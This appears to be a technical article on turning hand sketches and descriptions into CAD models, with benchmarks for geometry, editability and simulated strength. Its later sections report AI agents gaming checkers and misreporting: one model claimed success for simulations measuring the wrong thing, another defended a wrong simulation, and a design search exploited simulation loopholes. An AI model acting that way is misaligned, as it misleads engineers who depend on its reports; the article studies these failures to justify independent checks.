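IoU, or intersection over union, is the volume the generated and correct parts share, divided by the volume they cover together. G counts the changes needed to make their faces connect the same way. A program that fails to produce a valid solid gets −0.1.

The G term penalizes mistakes that hardly affect the volume. If the bracket is missing one hole, it lacks one cylindrical face and that face's two connections, so G is 3 if each change counts as one. That lowers the reward by 0.15, while the change in IoU lowers it by only about 0.01.

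The researchers then chose 100 models from the test set and asked volunteers to sketch them.

| Input | IoU, synthetic sketches | IoU, real sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch alone | 69.5% | 43.3% |
| Sketch and full description | 80.9% | 73.4% |

An IoU of 43% is low, about the overlap that a plate 9.2 mm thick would have with an intended 4 mm plate. Yet 97 of the 100 programs produced a valid solid from the sketch alone, so a file that opens without errors may still contain the wrong part. Zhang and colleagues show failures with distorted geometry or wrongly connected features, and report that HiCAD performs poorly on complex structures, cluttered sketches and unusual viewpoints.

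The good result seems to depend on the description, which contains far more than a designer would normally write at this stage. An AI model wrote each description using the part's CAD code, its measurements and a picture. On the full test set, the description alone gave an IoU of 74.3%, about the same as the real sketches and descriptions together. The sketches may therefore have added very little, although the samples differ, so this is not a direct comparison.

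The test was also easier than ordinary design in one respect, because the volunteers copied pictures of finished parts. A designer who is still inventing a part will leave more undecided. The general-purpose models in this comparison, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7, all scored below 10% on the sketches alone, but they are now too old to show what current models can do.

### Asking before drawing

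*Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProCAD, which uses two language models to turn a text description into a CadQuery program. The first, a clarifying agent, checks the description for missing or conflicting dimensions and asks the user about all of them in one message. It then writes a corrected description that includes the user's answers, and the second model, a coding agent, turns that into the program.

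To test ProCAD, the researchers had GPT-5-mini remove or contradict one or two dimensions in good descriptions, then play the user. They left 1,000 of the 2,469 test descriptions unchanged to see whether the agent would ask needless questions. They measured error by Chamfer distance, which is based on the gaps between points on the generated surface and the correct one. ProCAD's average error was about 80% lower than when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both jobs, and 0.9% of its models were invalid, compared with 4.8% for Claude.

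In one test that closely resembles the bracket, the description of an L-shaped block lacked a corner coordinate and the thickness. ProCAD asked about both, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only about the corner, so the coding agent had to guess the thickness.

ProCAD scored lower with real people than with simulated users. In a trial with 100 parts, people wrote the ambiguous descriptions and answered questions about them. CAD experts gave ProCAD 0.787 out of 1 for resolving the ambiguities, compared with 0.934 from an AI judge in the test with simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.700 in the trial with people. The share of invalid models was 12.2% whether ProCAD or Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the questions.

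Yuan and colleagues also analysed the 12.3% of simulated tests in which ProCAD did not fully resolve the problem. In 99.4% of these failures, it had asked too few questions. It succeeded in 98.2% of cases with one ambiguity, but only 77.1% of those with two. If it catches each problem independently, a 77.1% success rate with two problems implies about an 88% chance of catching each one. At that rate, it would catch all of seven problems only about 40% of the time.

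The researchers did not test descriptions with seven gaps, so this is a rough estimate. The bracket would be harder still, because ProCAD's instructions limit it to problems that affect the CAD model. Material, tolerances and loads need not change the shape, so ProCAD would have no reason to ask about them. It is also instructed to ask as few questions as possible, which suits a quick drawing better than a part for manufacture.

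More rounds of conversation may not help much. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the clarifying agent, the average error more than doubled when the agent could ask only one question instead of asking everything at once. Forcing a follow-up round raised the share of resolved ambiguities only from 80% to 81% and nearly tripled the total time. One thorough list of questions is therefore a sensible starting point for the bracket.

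The basic method should carry over to sketches: look for gaps, ask about them all at once, and write down the answers before generating the model. *CADDesigner* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that accepts sketches and text and discusses the requirements with the user. But ProCAD's success rates do not carry over, because gaps are harder to spot in a drawing. A text description that omits the hole diameter contains no number for it, but a drawn circle always has a size, which the software can measure and treat as the designer's choice. The software can also misread the 40, a problem that does not arise with ProCAD.

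### A sheet to confirm before generating CAD

A written record of these guesses lets the designer correct them before they affect the CAD model. Popescu and Iacob (2026) use a similar step in *Hand-drawn sketch to parametric 3D CAD*. According to Qi, they distinguish visible, inferred, assumed and missing information, and a person validates the interpretation before the system generates the model.

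For the bracket, "visible" means the sketch shows the item directly, and "inferred" means the software worked it out from the sketch. "Assumed" means the software chose a value without evidence from the sketch, and "missing" means there is no value yet.

The list of items should come from a fixed template, because a list generated by the model would omit any gap the model failed to detect. The designer answers every item, including those marked visible, since the software may have misread the drawing. A blank answer stops the process, but the designer may write "open", which keeps the item on the record until someone settles it.

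After entering the answers, the software should show the completed sheet once more. ProCAD sometimes asked the right question, received the right answer and then assigned the value to the wrong axis. The completed sheet for the bracket might look like this:

| Item | Software's draft | Mark | Designer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holes | Two | Visible | Correct |
| Written dimension | 40 | Visible | Correct |
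| Unit | Millimetres | Assumed | Correct |
| What the 40 measures | Centre to centre | Assumed | Correct |
| Hole diameter | 6.4 mm, by proportion | Inferred | 6 mm |
| Hole sizes | Equal | Inferred | Correct |
| Hole type | Plain, right through | Assumed | Correct |
| Width of upright leg | 60 mm, by proportion | Inferred | Correct |
| If the width changes | Holes stay 40 mm apart | Assumed | Correct |
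| Plate thickness | None | Missing | 4 mm |
| Inside corner | None | Missing | Open: show sharp and rounded versions |
| Tolerance on hole spacing | None | Missing | ±0.1 mm |
| Material | None | Missing | Open: settle before the strength calculation |
| Pump's hole pattern | None | Missing | Open: check against the pump's drawing |
| Attachment to the frame | None | Missing | Open: settle before making the part |
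| Weight, vibration and heat | None | Missing | Open: settle before the strength calculation |

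## Checking the generated CAD model

Someone can check the bracket against the numbers on the completed sheet instead of judging it by eye. Most of this work needs only a computer and should take minutes for a part this simple.

### Five checks, in order

Each check depends on the ones before it. For example, measuring a hole requires a file that opens. If a model fails a check and the software repairs it, the repaired model goes back to the first check.

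| Check | On the bracket | A fault it can find | A fault that still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file opens | Run the program, export a STEP file and load it in a different CAD program | A code error or an unreadable file | A shape with gaps in its surface |
| The solid is valid | Run the CAD program's geometry check | Open or crossing surfaces | A sound solid with a 3 mm plate |
| Dimensions and features match | Measure every item on the sheet | A wrong thickness, or a hole that stops halfway | A bracket that does not suit the pump |
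| Parts fit together | Add the pump, bolts and frame to the CAD model | Bolts that miss their holes | Holes that move when someone edits the width |
| Dimension changes preserve what they should | Widen the leg from 60 to 70 mm and measure again | Holes that end up 50 mm apart | A bracket that is too weak |

A valid solid has a closed surface that separates its inside from its outside. A model breaks this rule if it has a gap between two faces, if its surface passes through itself, or if more than two faces share an edge (a non-manifold edge). A face can also point the wrong way, so that software treats the inside of the part as the outside. These faults are often invisible on screen, but a program that calculates volume, stress or a cutting path may stop or give a wrong answer.

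The third check should use the exported file, not the program that produced it, because a variable named "hole_spacing" can hold the value 40 without affecting the model's geometry. *CADENGBENCH* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) exports every part it tests as a STEP file, reloads the file and measures the reloaded solid. The spacing in the CAD model should be exactly 40 mm, because the designer's ±0.1 mm is an allowance for the workshop, and an error in the model uses up part of it before machining starts.

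The designer did not specify the pump's hole pattern on the sheet, so the fourth check, which confirms the fit, has to wait until someone adds the pump's drawing.

### How a high shape score can hide a misplaced hole

Researchers who test thousands of generated parts often compare each whole shape with a correct reference model. One such score is intersection over union (IoU), which HiCAD's developers also used. For two solids A and B,

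IoU = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B)

A perfect match scores 1, and two solids that do not overlap score 0. Chamfer distance, the error measure in the ProCAD tests, compares points scattered over the two surfaces instead. It adds the average gap to the nearest point in each direction:

CD = (1/|P|) Σₚ min_q ‖p − q‖ + (1/|Q|) Σ_q minₚ ‖q − p‖

P and Q are the two sets of points, and |P| and |Q| are the numbers of points in them. A lower result is better. Doris, Sony and colleagues (2026) point out in *CADBENCH* that researchers sample different numbers of points and align the parts differently, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

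Suppose each leg of the bracket is 60 mm wide and 50 mm long, measured on the outside. With its two holes, the bracket contains about 22,814 mm³ of metal. Now suppose the software puts one hole 2 mm too far out, so the centres are 42 mm apart. The wrong hole still overlaps most of the right one. The generated bracket lacks a crescent of metal with a volume of 47 mm³ and has an extra crescent of the same size, so

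IoU = (22,814 − 47) / (22,814 + 47) = 0.996

The Chamfer distance is below 0.05 mm because about 99% of the surface is in the right place. But the bracket does not fit the pump. With 5 mm bolts in 6 mm holes, the hole spacing can be off by at most 1 mm. The IoU would still be 0.99 even if the misplaced hole were 10 mm too close to the other one.

The Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap instead of the average, would be 2 mm. That reveals a fault but doesn't identify the hole, while measuring the spacing directly does both.

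Doris and colleagues also use surface IoU, which measures how much of each surface lies close to the other. "Close" means within 1% of the diagonal of the box that encloses the part, which is 0.93 mm for this bracket. A hole 0.9 mm out of place would therefore not lower the score, although the error is nine times the designer's tolerance.

Even so, surface IoU is often the lower score. Given one grey picture of each part, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.412 for IoU and only 0.108 for surface IoU, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.382 and 0.106. CAD-Coder, a model trained for CAD, had a lower IoU than either (0.354) but the highest surface IoU of the image-based models (0.115). Doris and colleagues gave the general-purpose models no tools and no chance to correct their work, so the scores probably understate what those models can do as agents.

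Shape scores are also weak evidence of whether a model has understood the part. For *BenchCAD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 17,900 CAD programs covering 106 families of industrial parts, such as gears, springs and drills. GPT-5.3 reproduced the body of a hexagon-headed bolt correctly but left out the thread and the chamfer on the head. The researchers also gave models a working program and a written instruction to change it. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.3 closed an average of 86.5% of the gap in IoU between the original part and the target, Claude Opus 4.7 closed 85.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro closed 83.7%. But the volume-based test for unwanted changes can miss small shifts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it may not detect a hole that has moved by 2 mm.

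MUSE, another 2026 benchmark, focuses on whether a part described in words would work, could be made and would fit with other parts. It does not score edits, motion or strength, according to the comparison by Singh and colleagues.

### GPT-6 Astra on 55 engineering cases

Zou, Shen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 55 main tests at Zhejiang University and published the results in October 2026 in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*. The model ran at its "MAX" reasoning setting and could write and run code on a Linux server, search the web and revise its work any number of times. It had to finish within one turn, with no further help from a person. The team then checked the results separately.

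The tests that asked for a new CAD model used dimensioned drawings, written descriptions and clean computer-rendered images. None used a hand sketch, so the results do not show how well GPT-6 Astra would handle the designer's pencil drawing.

| Task | Cases | Result | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a part from its STEP file | 12 | All 12 correct | 2–4 minutes |
| Find the machined features in a STEP file | 6 | 3 fully correct | 24 minutes to 2 hours |
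| Build parts from drawings | 8 | All components valid in 6 cases; 1 of 3 multi-part cases assembled | 25–68 minutes |
| Build parts from text | 12 | All 12 met the listed requirements; 11 valid | 23 minutes to 3 hours 17 minutes |
| Build parts from rendered images | 6 | All 6 contained only valid solids, but with errors in size and detail | 9 minutes to 3 hours 41 minutes |
| Rebuild a STEP file as a parametric model | 11 | 6 valid; 4 of these also passed all ten edits | 1 minute to 1 hour 52 minutes |

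Of the three multi-part cases, those with more parts were harder. The four parts of a sliding assembly fitted together. All 11 parts of a vise were valid solids, but some overlapped when the team assembled them. A six-cylinder engine needed 28 part models, of which 25 were valid. The team could not assemble the engine because holes for pipes and for aligning the parts were missing or wrong. GPT-6 Astra also read an upside-down 6 on the engine drawing as a 9, so it made a bolt head 9 mm thick instead of 6 mm.

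A single part could also be a valid solid with the wrong geometry. In an engine block, some holes that should have gone right through stopped inside the metal, and a simple bracket lacked two small holes. GPT-6 Astra included both of the bracket's holes when the team reran the test with most of the dimensions removed from the drawing, and also when it had the full drawing but no web search. Taking information away should not improve the result, so chance probably explains the difference. The team ran each version only once, so the size of this run-to-run variation is unknown.

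Half of the 12 text descriptions specified a shape, and the other half specified what the part had to do. Each came with a list of 8 to 12 requirements, and GPT-6 Astra's designs met every requirement. But some of the designs had faults that the lists did not cover. A robotic gripper met all 12 of its requirements, and all 47 of its parts were valid. However, its motor shaft passed through its gear with a 0.1 mm gap around it and no screw to hold the two together, so the shaft could turn without moving the fingers. An impeller also met all its requirements, although the upper parts of its main blades did not touch the hub.

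The only invalid result in the main 12 tests was a six-legged robot chassis. Three of its 907 solids failed, all of them motor supports whose surfaces crossed themselves, and the file also contained 36 open shells. In the first of two harder tests outside the main 12, a seven-cylinder aircraft engine met every requirement on its list, but nine of its 394 solids were invalid. In the second, a model helicopter failed three of its 12 requirements. Its pitch links, which should tilt the rotor blades, ended about 3 mm short of the mechanism that moves them.

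The requirements for the designed parts also depended on calculations with assumed loads and materials. Zou and colleagues therefore warn that a full score does not prove a design works or is ready to manufacture.

**Images.** For this task, the team measured IoU on the part's outline in seven views rather than on its volume. Scores ranged from 0.879 to 0.992. The highest-scoring part, a sensor housing, was about 3.9 times too large in each direction. GPT-6 Astra made it 107 × 104 × 60 mm instead of about 27 × 26 × 15 mm. The digits match the housing's real dimensions in inches (1.07 × 1.04 × 0.60), but the pictures didn't show its scale. Users can avoid this mistake by supplying one known dimension and measuring it in the result.

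**Editable models.** In the last task, GPT-6 Astra received only a STEP file and rebuilt the part in the CAD program SolidWorks with named dimensions. Five of the 11 models contained invalid solids and were not tested further. The team made ten changes to each of the other six, one dimension at a time. Of the 60 changes, 52 worked, and four models passed all ten.

A close match to the original shape did not make a model safe to edit. One flanged housing had a root-mean-square error of only 0.056 mm, yet it failed six of its ten edits. When the team increased the depth of its side section from 36 to 54 mm, the new metal closed a hole. A control rod shaft had an error almost ten times as large, 0.53 mm, but passed every edit. In another housing, halving the diameter of a flange from 146 to 73 mm left the mounting holes where they had been, outside the smaller flange, so they disappeared. Even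 with such a drastic change, a well-built model would move the holes inwards or report an error.

The figure of 52 out of 60 overstates GPT-6 Astra's ability, because five of the six models that reached the editing test were simple parts and none was complex. The samples are also small, so four successes in 11 are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 69%, at 95% confidence. For the 12 successes in the text cases, the formula used earlier for growth runs gives a lower bound of 78% on the true rate. Both calculations treat the cases as a random sample, but the team selected them. Many of the original models are also public, so GPT-6 Astra may have seen some in training or found them on the web.

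The long completion times matter more in design than in a one-off test. Complex text cases took 1 hour 37 minutes on average, and the longest image case, a vehicle chassis, took 3 hours 41 minutes. These times exclude the team's own checking. A designer who wants to compare five versions of a pump bracket may be quicker changing a dimension by hand.

### What the agent's own checks caught and missed

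GPT-6 Astra usually built a model, inspected it and revised it, averaging four rounds in the text cases. The revisions corrected some serious mistakes. In an early version of a V8 engine block, the cooling channels opened into a central recess and some long passages were closed. The first saved version of the block met only one of the 12 requirements, but the last met all 12 and was a valid solid. In a bench vise model, GPT-6 Astra found and removed overlaps between moving parts.

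But it missed the gripper's loose gear and the helicopter's disconnected links. It could also improve one measurement without fixing a more basic fault. For a lathe chuck, it reduced the average surface error from 1.13 to 0.42 mm over four rounds, but the finished file still had an invalid solid and 371 faces that belonged to no solid. Some revisions made the CAD model worse. When GPT-6 Astra rebuilt a V8 block without web search, the error rose from 2.6 to 5.9 mm before falling to 1.6 mm, and neither of the final solids was valid.

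The agent seems better at reducing an error it has measured than at noticing an unstated requirement. For the bracket, it would help to give the agent the confirmed sheet and ask it to report a measured value for every item. Someone should then repeat the measurements with separate software, since an agent that misread the sheet could make the same mistake in its report.

### CADEngBench: parts that run, fit and bend as they should

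The benchmark from Singh and colleagues, published in August 2026, is larger and more uniform, but it tested older AI models. It has 300 parts, 159 from BenchCAD and 141 from a collection of Autodesk Fusion 360 designs. For each part, the AI model had to write a CadQuery program from a description and pictures. In a separate task, it had to edit an existing CAD model.

The checks for new parts have four levels:

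1. The program runs and gives a valid solid, which survives export to a STEP file and back.
2. The dimensions, holes and other listed features are right. Where the checks apply, walls must be at least 1 mm thick, and holes must be at least 2 mm wide and no deeper than eight times their diameter.
3. The part changes correctly when the software rebuilds it with several values of one named dimension, and everything that should stay the same does.
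4. The part responds to a load like the reference part. This level uses finite element analysis (FEA), which divides a part into many small elements and calculates its stress and deformation.

Eight models each wrote 300 programs, 2,400 in total. Of these, 1,030 (43%) ran and gave valid solids, and only 432 (18% of all programs) also passed the engineering and manufacturability checks.

| Model | Valid solid | Also meets engineering checks | Passes dimension changes | Passes edit to existing CAD | Agrees with reference in FEA |
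|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 28.3% | 41.4% | 66.7% | 35.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.3% | 24.3% | 41.0% | 67.0% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 72.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.0% | 12.7% | 34.0% | 60.7% | 27.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 47.3% | 13.3% | 30.7% | 59.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.3% | 22.0% | 31.6% | 70.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 29.3% | 8.3% | 16.5% | 68.3% | 34.5% |
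| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.3% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 61.7% | 36.6% |

These percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Each model gave one answer and could not run its program or correct an error. Seven of the eight had no reasoning stage, and Gemini 3 Flash had a minimal one. In the Zhejiang tests, GPT-6 Astra could reason, run its program and revise its answers. The newer models in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* also worked as agents. The kinds of fault are more likely to apply to current agents than the rates are.

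A checker should change a dimension and measure the result, because a named value in the program may not control the shape. One part from Gemini 3 Flash passed the first two levels, and its program had a named value for the size of a chamfer, but that value had no effect. The software rebuilt the part with six different values and got exactly the same shape each time.

All eight models were better at editing existing designs than at creating new ones. Edits succeeded in 247 of 248 attempts when a Fusion design consisted of a single independent body, but the success rate fell to between 40% and 46% when the design's history included joins, cuts or several bodies. A workshop that already has a good bracket may therefore do better to ask for a change to it, but the holes cut through the plate still need checking afterwards.

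The fourth level covers 164 parts. The evaluation software applies the same material, supports and load to the generated part and the reference, then compares their stress, their largest movement and a third quantity that depends on the type of load. When a force acts on a surface, each result must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference value. The limits are wider for stress in parts under acceleration. Of 1,726 comparisons, 593 (34%) passed. In 573 cases, the software could not divide the part into elements or find where to apply the load. In another 554, the calculation finished but the part broke a limit or disagreed with the reference. The solver failed only five times. The last column of the table counts only parts that reached this stage, so Qwen3.5-35B could come second there despite producing the fewest valid solids.

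One generated flange failed because its program wrongly tied the base of its conical section and its circle of bolt holes to the flange's radius. Changing the radius therefore moved both features, which should have stayed in place. The solver ran without error at every size, but at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 megapascals (MPa), compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference.

Neither stress is dangerous, since both are below the benchmark's limit of 125 MPa. The flange failed because its stress was three times the reference value. Stress rises in proportion to load in this type of analysis, so under 50 times the load the reference would reach about 58 MPa and the generated flange about 172 MPa, which is over the limit. An engineer who calculated the strength only at the original radius could miss this. In 22 of 435 matched cases, the verdict at another size differed from the verdict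 at the original size.

Singh and colleagues chose the materials and loads themselves because the source designs did not include them. They also state that passing their manufacturability checks does not guarantee that a part can be made. The checks leave out factors such as tool access, tolerances and surface finish.

In a separate set of tests on joints, the same eight models received 120 pairs of parts and had to say which faces or edges meet and how the joint moves. Their first choice of faces or edges was right in 542 of 960 attempts, but they also identified the type of joint and the role of each part in only 143 of those. After checks on the joint's position and movement, 110 of the 960 attempts (11.5%) passed. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass rate, at 15.8%. A model may therefore put a pump shaft in the right hole but treat it as fixed when it should turn.

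### Changing the bracket on purpose

A checker can apply the same kind of test to the bracket in a few minutes:

| Change | What should follow | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Plate thickness, 4 to 5 mm | Both holes still go right through | Hole diameter and spacing |
| Leg width, 60 to 70 mm | The holes stay centred on the wider leg | 40 mm spacing |
| Hole spacing, 40 to 45 mm | Both holes move outwards by 2.5 mm | Leg width and hole diameter |
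| Hole diameter, 6 to 7 mm | Both holes grow | Hole centres and plate thickness |

The first change exposes a common fault. If the program cuts each hole to a fixed depth of 4 mm, thickening the plate to 5 mm leaves 1 mm of metal across the end of each hole. After each change, the checker should run the validity check and measure the whole part again, then restore the old value and confirm that the original bracket comes back. The checker should repeat this test at the smallest and largest sizes the workshop expects to use.

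Neither Zou's team nor Singh's changed two dimensions at once, but designers often do. Narrowing the leg from 60 mm to 50 mm, with the holes still 40 mm apart, leaves 2 mm of metal between each hole and the side of the leg. Increasing the hole spacing to 45 mm on the 60 mm leg leaves 4.5 mm. Either change alone gives a usable shape, but when both are made, each hole extends 0.5 mm past the side of the leg.

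## Testing strength by simulation

The pump bracket can pass every geometry check and still bend too far or break. Finite element analysis (FEA) can predict this before anyone makes the part. The result depends on how the engineer describes the part's material, supports and loads, most of which the CAD model doesn't include.

### The steps of an analysis

To analyse the bracket, an engineer works through seven steps:

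1. Geometry: import the STEP file and remove details that do not affect strength, such as engraved text.
2. Material: enter its stiffness and its yield strength, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently.
3. Supports: mark the faces that cannot move, such as those bolted to the frame.
4. Loads: give the size and direction of each force and the face it acts on.
5. Mesh: divide the solid into small elements that meet at points called nodes.
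6. Solution: calculate how far each node moves, and from that the stress in each element.
7. Acceptance limit: compare the results with the highest stress and movement the design allows.

For small movements of an elastic material, the sixth step solves

Ku = f

where f lists the forces on the nodes, K describes the stiffness of the meshed part, and u lists the unknown movements. Programs usually report von Mises stress, which combines the stresses at a point into one figure that an engineer can compare with the yield strength.

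A sketch supplies only part of the first step. The bracket's confirmed sheet leaves open the material, the attachment to the frame and the loads, and its strength can't be calculated without them. Better drawings help only a little. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets up an FEA from an engineering diagram and a written description. It takes the material properties and load sizes from the text. It scored 0.60 out of 1 for detecting supports, the highest of the seven systems compared. If the diagram has no dimensions, the system keeps the proportions but does not recover the true size. That is a serious gap in a strength calculation, because doubling every dimension of a part cuts its stress under the same force to a quarter.

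### A plate fixed at one end

An engineer can check a simple case by hand. Take a flat plate fixed at one end, with a force F pushing sideways on the free end (a cantilever). If the plate has length L, the bending moment at the fixed end is FL. A plate of width b and thickness t has a section modulus, its resistance to bending, of bt²/6. The highest stress is therefore

σ = 6FL/(bt²)

A load of 100 N is about the weight of a 10 kg pump. On a plate 100 mm long, 20 mm wide and 5 mm thick, this load causes a stress of 120 MPa. Making the plate 20% thinner, at 4 mm, raises the stress by 56% to 187.5 MPa.

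Suppose the plate is steel with a yield strength of 235 MPa, and the engineer divides that by a safety factor of 1.5. The stress limit is then about 157 MPa, so the 5 mm plate passes and the 4 mm plate fails. The free end of the 4 mm plate also moves almost twice as far, 1.56 mm instead of 0.80 mm.

### A correct solution to the wrong problem

The next table shows how the calculated stress in the 4 mm plate changes if someone describes the load or supports wrongly.

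| Description given to the solver | Highest stress |
|---|---|
| One end fixed, 100 N across the free end (correct) | 187.5 MPa |
| One end fixed, 100 N spread along the plate | 93.8 MPa |
| Both ends fixed, 100 N spread along the plate | 15.6 MPa |
| One end fixed, 100 N pulling lengthwise | 1.25 MPa |

Even if the solver is accurate, any of these four wrong descriptions would let a plate pass when it should fail. A picture of the plate with its deformation exaggerated would reveal most of these mistakes. The engineer should also check that the forces at the supports balance the intended load in size and direction.

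The mesh can also introduce errors. Large elements can average away a narrow stress peak. Repeating the analysis with elements half the size shows whether the result has settled. At a perfectly sharp inside corner it never does, because the calculated stress keeps rising as the elements get smaller. The designer hasn't specified a radius for the bracket's inside corner, so someone has to choose one before the calculated stress there is meaningful.

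AI models make set-up mistakes that are hard to spot. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that, on average, the eight best open-weight models it tested produced nothing the solver could run in 9.9% of tasks. In 17.1%, they produced a simulation that ran but contained an error in its physics or motion. People make such mistakes too. The best proprietary model found roughly as many errors in the researchers' own tasks and reference solutions as it made itself on the first two levels of the test.

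The mistakes can be as simple as the ones in the table. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists a valid material assigned to the wrong region among the recurring failures, and warns that a model's correction can damage parts of the input that already worked. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), Starostina, Hermann and colleagues asked six language models to set up a study of a metal bar from a plain description. Five succeeded in most of their sessions, but Qwen 3.5 succeeded in only one of nine. In three of its failures, it reported success for a simulation that measured something else, including one that pulled the bar with zero force.

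Asking the agent to justify its result may not help. *False Summit and Silent Drift* documents an agent that defended a wrong simulation with sophisticated and consistent arguments. When prompted further, it offered more justification instead of correcting the error. A hand calculation like the one above is a better test because it does not depend on the agent's account of its own work.

### Hephaestus-CCX: 50 briefs and 800 designs

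An agent can also use FEA results to improve a design. Son, Park and colleagues tested this in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (May 2026), using a benchmark called Hephaestus-CCX. It has 50 engineering briefs, 20 for single parts and 30 for assemblies. The team selected them from a pool of 466 based on patents, supplier datasheets, engineering standards and student competitions.

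Every requirement in a brief is typed, with a category, a measured quantity, a numerical limit and the load cases it applies to, so a program can mark it as a pass or a fail. One brief asks for the tubular frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle. The main tubes must have an outside diameter of 25.4 mm, and their stress must stay at or below 246.7 MPa in four load cases. The frame may move by no more than 25 mm at the driver's helmet, and it must not buckle below 1.5 times the rollover load.

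The agent writes a CadQuery program, exports a STEP file and names the faces where the supports and loads act. A fixed template supplies the rest of the analysis, and the free FEA program CalculiX solves it. The team tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model ran at its two highest reasoning settings, which gave eight combinations and 400 first attempts.

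None of the 400 designs met every requirement in its brief. The agents then received one report listing the failed requirements and submitted 400 revised designs, of which one passed. The table gives the average share of requirements met before and after that report.

| Model and reasoning setting | Single parts | Assemblies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 25.9% → 39.4% | 15.0% → 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 28.2% → 38.1% | 8.3% → 39.2% |
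| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 21.6% → 38.0% | 9.8% → 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 23.3% → 42.1% | 8.4% → 31.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 27.5% → 29.1% | 10.7% → 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, xhigh | 32.7% → 31.4% | 6.6% → 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, max | 25.4% → 28.8% | 6.2% → 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, xhigh | 28.7% → 33.3% | 11.8% → 23.4% |

The average gain was 13.4 percentage points. A higher reasoning setting did not reliably help, but information about the failures usually did. The software around the model also affected the results. In a separate test, GPT-5.5, running in a program called OpenCode, passed one assembly on its first attempt.

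The longest run gave GPT-5.5 up to ten attempts at each brief. The model wrote a structured plan before the CAD program, and later inspected 21 pictures of each design, some see-through. After the sixth attempt, the reports also included how far each design was from the limit and which load case it had failed. The average share of requirements met rose from 38.8% after one round of feedback to 60.5%, and 9 of the 50 designs passed fully. On its first attempts at the same setting, before any feedback, GPT-5.5 had met only about 16%.

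Each brief took an average of 68 minutes of model time, compared with about ten minutes for two attempts. The team made this long run only once, because of the cost, and reports no error bars. If the 50 briefs were a random sample, nine passes would be consistent with a true pass rate of about 9% to 31%. Newer models have replaced all four that the team tested, so the low pass rates are weak evidence about current agents.

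The nine successes also involved different kinds of repair. An overly slender steel column became a braced box column, a real structural improvement. In three other cases the design was already mostly sound, and the main repair was to supply a mass or another value under the name the checker required. A spacecraft panel passed after the agent replaced its solid material with the properties of a lightweight sandwich panel, which cut its mass per square metre from about 70 kg to 4.2 kg. The outline stayed the same, so the workshop would have to know to build a sandwich panel.

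### When a design fits its checker

An agent that receives the checker's results ten times may learn to satisfy the checker without making a better part. Son and colleagues reply that engineers also know their requirements from the start and revise a design until analysis shows that it meets them. The agents had no access to the evaluation files or the solver's raw logs.

This is a good answer for the requirements themselves, since hiding the 25 mm limit would make no sense. But an agent can also exploit the way a program tests a requirement. In Hephaestus-CCX, the agent names the faces that carry the load. One robot arm passed after the agent rebuilt it as a hollow beam with wide faces at its root and tip. The beam was probably a better structure, but a wider face also spreads the simulated load, so the calculated stress can fall even if the real load acts at a single point.

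Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, document clear cases of an AI exploiting flaws in a simulation. The AI searched for arrangements of solar panels that collect the most energy in a day. Its first designs appeared to be about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of the panels floated in mid-air. The researchers added a check that every panel connects to the ground. The search then found slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacked panels that let the simulated light pass through solid material. After the team closed these loopholes, the best design collected 2.9% more energy than a human-designed shape with the same panel area.

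Ordinary optimisers do this too. In their main experiment, Starostina and colleagues redesigned a magnesium stent, a tubular scaffold that holds a blood vessel open. They compared GPT-6 Astra with Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser, and found several ways to get a misleading score:

- When the researchers removed the physics from the prompt, GPT-6 Astra moved a link away from a point where the simulation artificially held the stent. The strain did not improve, and the stent shortened 66% more as it expanded.
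- Some proposals made the stent longer, which reduces its shortening as a percentage without any real benefit. The team therefore set the limit in millimetres.
- Tosca kept lowering the stress it was targeting while strain built up in regions outside that target. One element reached 2.7 times the highest strain in the material data.
- On a simpler part, a plate with a hole, Tosca created a sharp step that its coarse mesh could not resolve. The peak stress was 95.5 MPa on that mesh and 109.4 MPa on a finer one.

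### Tests the designer has not seen

One remedy is to withhold some load cases, or a whole simulation, from the designer until the design is final. In the stent study, Dirk Steglich ran one of GPT-6 Astra's designs through a fuller model that the agent never saw. Steglich supplied the original stent and works at the same German research centre as most of the team. The fuller model included squeezing the stent onto its balloon and the damage that builds up in the metal. It took 17 hours to run for the original stent and 39 hours for the new design, compared with about two hours per run for the model the agent used.

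The strain measure fell by 25% in the agent's model but by only 14% in the fuller one. Damage at the worst point was 63% lower, so the improvement was real. The fuller model also showed drawbacks. The new stent needed about 16% more force to squeeze, some of its bends touched each other, and 8.6% of the metal, up from 7.0%, passed the point where small voids start to join up. The fuller model also used a different magnesium alloy, which may be part of the reason the gain was smaller.

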